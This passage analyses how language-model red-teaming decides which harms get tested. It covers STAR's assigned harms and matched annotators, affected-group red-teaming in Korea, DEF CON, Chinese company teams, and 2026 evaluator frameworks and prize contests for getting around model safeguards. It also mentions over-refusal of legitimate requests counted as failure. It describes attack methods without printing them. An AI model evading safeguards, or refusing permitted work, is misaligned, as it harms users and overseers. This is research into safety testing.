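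Judges can also remove topics from a dataset. One practitioner used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in existing conversations, then kept only those whose replies Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, marked as harmful. If neither tool detects a harm, a filter like this discards the prompts about it. Anyone who later trains a model on the remaining prompts then gets no examples of that harm from them, even if people in the original conversations asked about it many times.

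Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are little evidence of how large AI companies choose their data.

The practitioners had good reasons for reusing datasets. Some had found few available when they started. One chose a dataset that earlier papers had used, to make the comparison with them fair. If two teams use different prompts and different judges, a difference in their success rates may have nothing to do with their models. Röttger and colleagues see the trend towards reuse as a sign that the field is maturing, and they want more standardisation. The nine popular benchmarks they examined used 26 publicly available safety datasets between them, but 17 of those appeared in only one benchmark.

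Cost is the other main reason. One practitioner's competition produced more than 2 million chats, too many to pay people to read. Another said human evaluators were hard to recruit even for the final step. Reusing prompts also saves money on collecting new attacks and spares another group of workers from reading abusive replies.

Some problems with reuse are easy to reduce. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, check the judge against a small sample labelled by people, and consider reporting results from more than one judge. Checking against human labels could have caught the refusals about bombs that OpenAI's tool counted as harmful.

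## Ways of moving the choice away from the individual red-teamer

Reusing old prompts spreads the choices of the people who wrote them. An organisation that collects new attacks can let someone other than a crowdworker choose what to target: an organiser who assigns harms, members of a group affected by the harms, a manager with a checklist, or the writers of a policy. These people have blind spots too, though not always the same ones as crowdworkers.

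### Assigning the harm

In Google DeepMind's *STAR* project, a program writes the instructions for each conversation by filling in up to five settings. The instructions specify which rule from a content policy the red-teamer should get the model to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), and what kind of use to imitate, such as entertainment or a search for information. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picks the group to target by race, gender or both. The red-teamer chooses only the topic and has to commit to it before the conversation starts.

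One red-teamer might have to use the model for entertainment and, with moderate pressure, get it to stereotype Hispanic women. She has some room for invention and could choose a sitcom about a cleaning company, but the organiser controls how many attacks each rule and each group receives. If the policy has no rule about exploiting relatives, no instruction will lead her to ask about pressuring an ageing parent over a will.

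Red-teamers held 8,360 of these conversations in January 2024. The conversations averaged about 16 turns, far more than most of Anthropic's. The paper gives the number of red-teamers as 227 in one place and 286 in another. The organisers paid them for their time instead of per completed task, so nobody earned more by repeating a template.

The researchers spread attacks fairly evenly across the target groups, except where they could not recruit enough people, as with Asian men, Hispanic men and non-binary people. This even spread helped them notice a pattern that could easily have been hidden if red-teamers had chosen their own targets. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped replies about any one race or gender, but it produced more of them about some combinations of race and gender than others, particularly some groups of non-white women.

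### Who judges the reply

In *STAR*, the red-teamer first judges whether the model broke the rule. Two other people then rate the conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and give their reasons. When an attack targets a group, the organisers try to use annotators from that group. Medical professionals rate conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs.

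If the two ratings are at least two points apart, a third person reads both explanations and adds a rating and a reason. This step is called arbitration, but the project keeps all three ratings. The written reasons show that people disagreed about whether a fictional story could break the rule against stereotypes. Some also blamed the red-teamer when the model gave a harmful reply only after a long effort to trick it.

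Matching annotators to the group changed some verdicts. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of the hate speech conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's combined figures are less reliable. It gives 45% for group members, but for outsiders it gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Even 39% looks wrong, because the same table gives outsiders 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, and a combined rate can't be lower than both of its parts.

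The two sets of annotators also seemed to notice different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more likely to excuse a reply with a disclaimer.

Expert or matched annotators applying a specific rule still often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no verdicts. Those figures are not strictly comparable with the kappas for Anthropic's attacks, but they are in the same range.

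### Did assigned harms cover more ground?

The *STAR* researchers compared their conversations with Anthropic's transcripts, with data from a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, and with ordinary conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved in an undesired way. They drew up to 4,000 conversations from each source, mapped them by similarity, and used a program to divide the map into 20 clusters, which reviewers then named. Nine of the clusters appear below, as percentages of each source:

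| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Creative writing and explicit sexual content | 16.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Crime and malicious use | 15.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Drugs and explosives | 9.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7 | 1.2 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| Racism | 2.0 | 2.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7 | 3.8 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
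| Personal and financial data | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 30.1 |

Malicious acts, crime, drugs and explosives together account for 45% of Anthropic's conversations and 7% of those from *STAR*. The two clusters about bias and racism account for 6% of Anthropic's conversations and 42% of *STAR*'s. The difference is mostly due to the instructions from *STAR*'s organisers, who had concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes.

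The researchers conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than highly structured ones, but their counts support this only in part. The effective number, used earlier to measure how few workers chose Anthropic's topics, can also measure how evenly conversations are spread over the 20 clusters. It is about 8.3 for Anthropic, 7.4 for *STAR* and 10.3 for DEF CON. Anthropic's workers, who chose freely, spread their conversations slightly more evenly than *STAR*'s, who were assigned harms.

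DEF CON complicates the comparison further. The paper treats it as another open-ended exercise, but *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports that its organisers gave participants a list of 21 kinds of harm. If so, the exercise with the widest spread used a list. These numbers are weak evidence, because they depend on where the program drew the boundaries between clusters, and one of DEF CON's larger clusters is about mathematics. They do suggest that the breadth of a list matters more than whether there is one.

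The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for every method. Advice and recommendations make up 30% of the conversations that users flagged, but about 1% or less of each red-team collection. A question about a father's will might belong in this category. The row doesn't measure harm, since some users may have flagged a conversation only because of a poor restaurant recommendation. Still, neither free choice nor assignment led red-teamers to the kind of conversation that users flagged most often.

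Red-teamers who are assigned rules also have little reason to try the kind of attack that Anthropic's reviewers could only tag "Other", though they can report that the model broke a different rule. This drawback isn't visible in the clusters. A project could assign rules for four conversations out of five and leave the fifth open, which would give the mix of list and free exploration that Ganguli and colleagues suggested.

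### Red-teaming by the people a harm targets

Affected people can write the attacks as well as judge the replies. In the South Korean study of stereotypes about regional universities, Kim and colleagues chose the stereotype, while the participants chose the scenes and decided which replies were harmful. From 117 people who showed interest, the researchers excluded seven with possible signs of trauma and selected 20 who had experienced the prejudice. Each participant spent 45 minutes attacking a chatbot they knew or wanted to attack, usually ChatGPT, and then gave an interview. The participants counted 52 of their 82 attacks as successes and 16 as failures, and found the other 14 too ambiguous to judge.

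Many of the replies participants flagged contained no insult. The most common problem, marked 35 times, was a reply that assumed that regional universities are inferior. Participants marked another 27 passages that described discrimination as a fact without criticising it. They consistently objected when a chatbot advised someone to overcome the prejudice through personal effort, because this treated the prejudice as fixed. A filter that searches for abusive words would probably let such advice through.

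Experiencing prejudice did not always make participants judge replies more strictly. When a chatbot backed up a stereotype with statistics, many participants marked the reply as safe even though it upset them, because they thought they should be objective.

The participants believed that outsiders would have missed much of this. One said that someone who had never faced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't test that belief. *STAR* offers a partial test, since it assigned half the attacks on each group to members and half to other people, and found no significant difference in success rate between the two. Belonging to the group therefore seems to matter more for flagging than for attacking. However, that result comes from English-language attacks concerning race and gender, and a success rate doesn't measure whether an attack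 found something new.

Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply during the session, and they became more conscious of stigma and less confident that others valued their group. Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One participant, whose attacks all failed, described the shame of trying to get ChatGPT to agree that people like them were inferior. Even so, 14 participants wanted more time, and most said they would do it again.

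Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the distress came from reading abuse of one's own group and how much from reading abuse of any kind. But these volunteers had been screened, worked only one short session, and had a counselling specialist watching for distress. A company that paid people by the task to do this all day would probably do more harm, and matching annotators to groups would give the worst material to the people it demeans.

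Kim and colleagues suggest giving red-teamers credit for good replies as well as bad ones. They propose this mainly to protect the participants, who found some of the chatbots' supportive answers comforting. It would also provide examples of good refusals, which the HH dataset mostly lacked.

### Public events

At DEF CON, members of the public tested models from eight developers for 21 listed problems, such as bias and factual errors. The organisers scored the event like a capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve set challenges. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants in red-teaming events and observed three public events for their 2025 report, published by the research institute Data & Society.

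Interviewees disagreed about giving red-teamers a list of known problems to test for. One liked being able to test a system for ten known problems, but warned that even when organisers encourage people to look further, "they often lean back on that list". Another practitioner objected that telling crowdworkers what counts as harmful erases the workers' own values. Someone who preferred loose instructions hoped they would reveal harms the organisers had not considered.

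Participants also tested things that few organisers would have known to ask about. A student at DEF CON asked about the small town in India she came from and received a vague answer. At an event in Tulsa, Oklahoma, a model could not answer questions about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia whose site is now under a reservoir. Both might be classed as factual failures on a list, but only someone with local knowledge would think to try them.

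A company won't necessarily take up a problem just because someone has found it. One practitioner explained that colleagues resist making a policy from a single example, so people first look for more cases and check whether they resemble a known harm. If they don't, somebody has to create a new label, which takes a long time. Measuring one problem first also delays work on the others. Someone who got a chatbot to help pressure a father over a will would have a single odd example and, quite possibly, no label for it. The staff who decide what to measure could therefore drop a harm that the public had found.

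Companies rarely told outside red-teamers what they had done with the results. Confidentiality agreements also led some contractors to keep a safety problem to themselves, because reporting it to the company might have stopped them from speaking about it in public later.

Singh and colleagues argue that these events give the public a narrow role, since people test systems that companies have already built and have no direct say in how companies build them. The results may help train the next model, but the developer still decides which results to use. One student who took part in DEF CON worried that companies were "just harvesting data".

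### Company teams

Inside a company, managers can narrow the search before anyone writes a prompt. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work for companies, universities and government projects. One was on a team of four working on a bot that comments on social media posts. Each member monitored a set of keywords, and the team discussed nothing else. Another tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. The tester could write any prompt but checked only whether the chatbot repeated a listed term. This check would miss a harmful answer that used none of the terms, such as advice on cheating a father out of his house.

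Regulation can encourage this. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would probably go after only the worst. That goal gives a team no reason to look for harms that regulators haven't named.

Managers also intervened when red-teaming was too successful. One team testing weather software broke into the system behind it and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The team's managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defending team to win. Eleven of the interviewees said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, when fixing a serious problem is expensive and delays the release.

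This is much closer to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by power than anything in Anthropic's crowdwork. The managers and red-teamers wanted different things, and the red-teamers gave way under pressure. People inside the company knew about the flaw, but it still stayed off the agenda.

Working closely with developers can also limit red-teamers' imagination. One interviewee said that those who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults related to that training. Bringing in outsiders can help, and one company had trained unusually aggressive users to join its tests. But when Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent, ranging from teenagers to a shop's customers.

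Managers also decided who did the flagging. At one company, men who disliked reviewing AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. The women's judgments then became the company's standard for that material, for reasons that had little to do with expertise.

The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited interviewees through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience. The keyword lists may also result as much from Chinese regulation as from company habits. But the accounts are specific and believable evidence of how managers can limit a search.

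### Policies and outside testing in 2026

The people who write a model's policy decide what counts as a failure before anyone attacks. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec pairs rules with examples of good and bad replies. In one example that Singh and colleagues reproduce, a developer has told the chatbot to teach algebra through hints, and a pupil asks for the full solution. The approved reply keeps giving hints. A red-teamer who gets the full solution has found a violation, whether or not they see any harm in it. Such documents also appear to affect refusals, as GPT-4o's treatment of adult topics suggested. Anthropic's constitution serves a similar purpose for Claude.

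*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the data and testing company Scale AI, also advises teams to agree on what counts as a violation before they begin. It recommends scoring the request and the reply separately, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Separate scores would show when a request was harmless or when two replies were equally terrible, which Anthropic's 2022 flags could not, but only for the subjects that the organiser had chosen to test.

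Developers now also influence what outside testers examine. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with independent evaluators, amid doubts about the field's science and independence. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published in September 2026 and wants outside assessors to follow. An assessor who keeps to the developer's areas will mostly test for things that already worry the developer. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable when a finding could help an attacker.

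Transluce, which evaluates models, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A security vulnerability must be clearly defined, widely agreed to be undesirable, exploitable and fixable. Transluce tells developers about these vulnerabilities before it tells the public. Most problems with a model's behaviour count as behavioural flaws. Advice on pressuring a parent almost certainly would, because people disagree about where persuasion ends and no single fix would stop a model from giving such advice.

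People still invent attacks, and on a much larger scale than in 2022. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and 19 public competitions that supply attacks for testing new models. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for getting around the safeguards of leading companies' models, with a new focus on AI agents. Competitors can invent any method they like, but they have less freedom over the harm, because Gray Swan measures nine risk areas and its tests include whether a model will help with chemical or biological weapons. Prizes for breaking safeguards are also a poor way to discover harms that no safeguard covers yet.

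Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance leaves more room for discovery. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts that will help identify emerging risks. If Microsoft lets the regional experts choose what to test, they could contribute local knowledge that American crowdworkers lacked.

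It is less clear how many open-ended attacks still end up in refusal training. The same attack can be used for testing, training or both, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to keep them out of training data. Refusal training is also only one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a combination of model alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring. When one of those safeguards blocks a request about weapons, the user gets no answer even if no red-teamer's flag taught the model to refuse.

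People outside the companies therefore still supply much of the ingenuity, but developers and evaluators more often name the harm. The table compares the main ways of dividing the work:

| Method | Who selects | Who flags | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended crowdwork | Each red-teamer | The same red-teamer | Harms that are upsetting, slow to probe or technical |
| Assigned harms | Organiser, with the topic left to the red-teamer | Matched or expert annotators, sometimes with an arbitrator | Harms outside the policy |
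| Affected people | Researchers choose the harm, participants the scenes | Participants | Harms to groups that nobody recruits |
| Public events with a list | Organisers, then participants within the list | Contest scoring, then company staff | Harms with no label |
| Company teams | Managers, clients and regulators | Staff, often with a checklist | Harm in polite language and flaws that are costly to fix |
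| Written principles with an AI judge | Whoever supplies the prompts | A model applying the principles | Harms missing from the prompts |
| Outside evaluators and prize contests | Developers and evaluators choose the risk areas, competitors the tactics | Evaluators | Everyday harms outside those areas |
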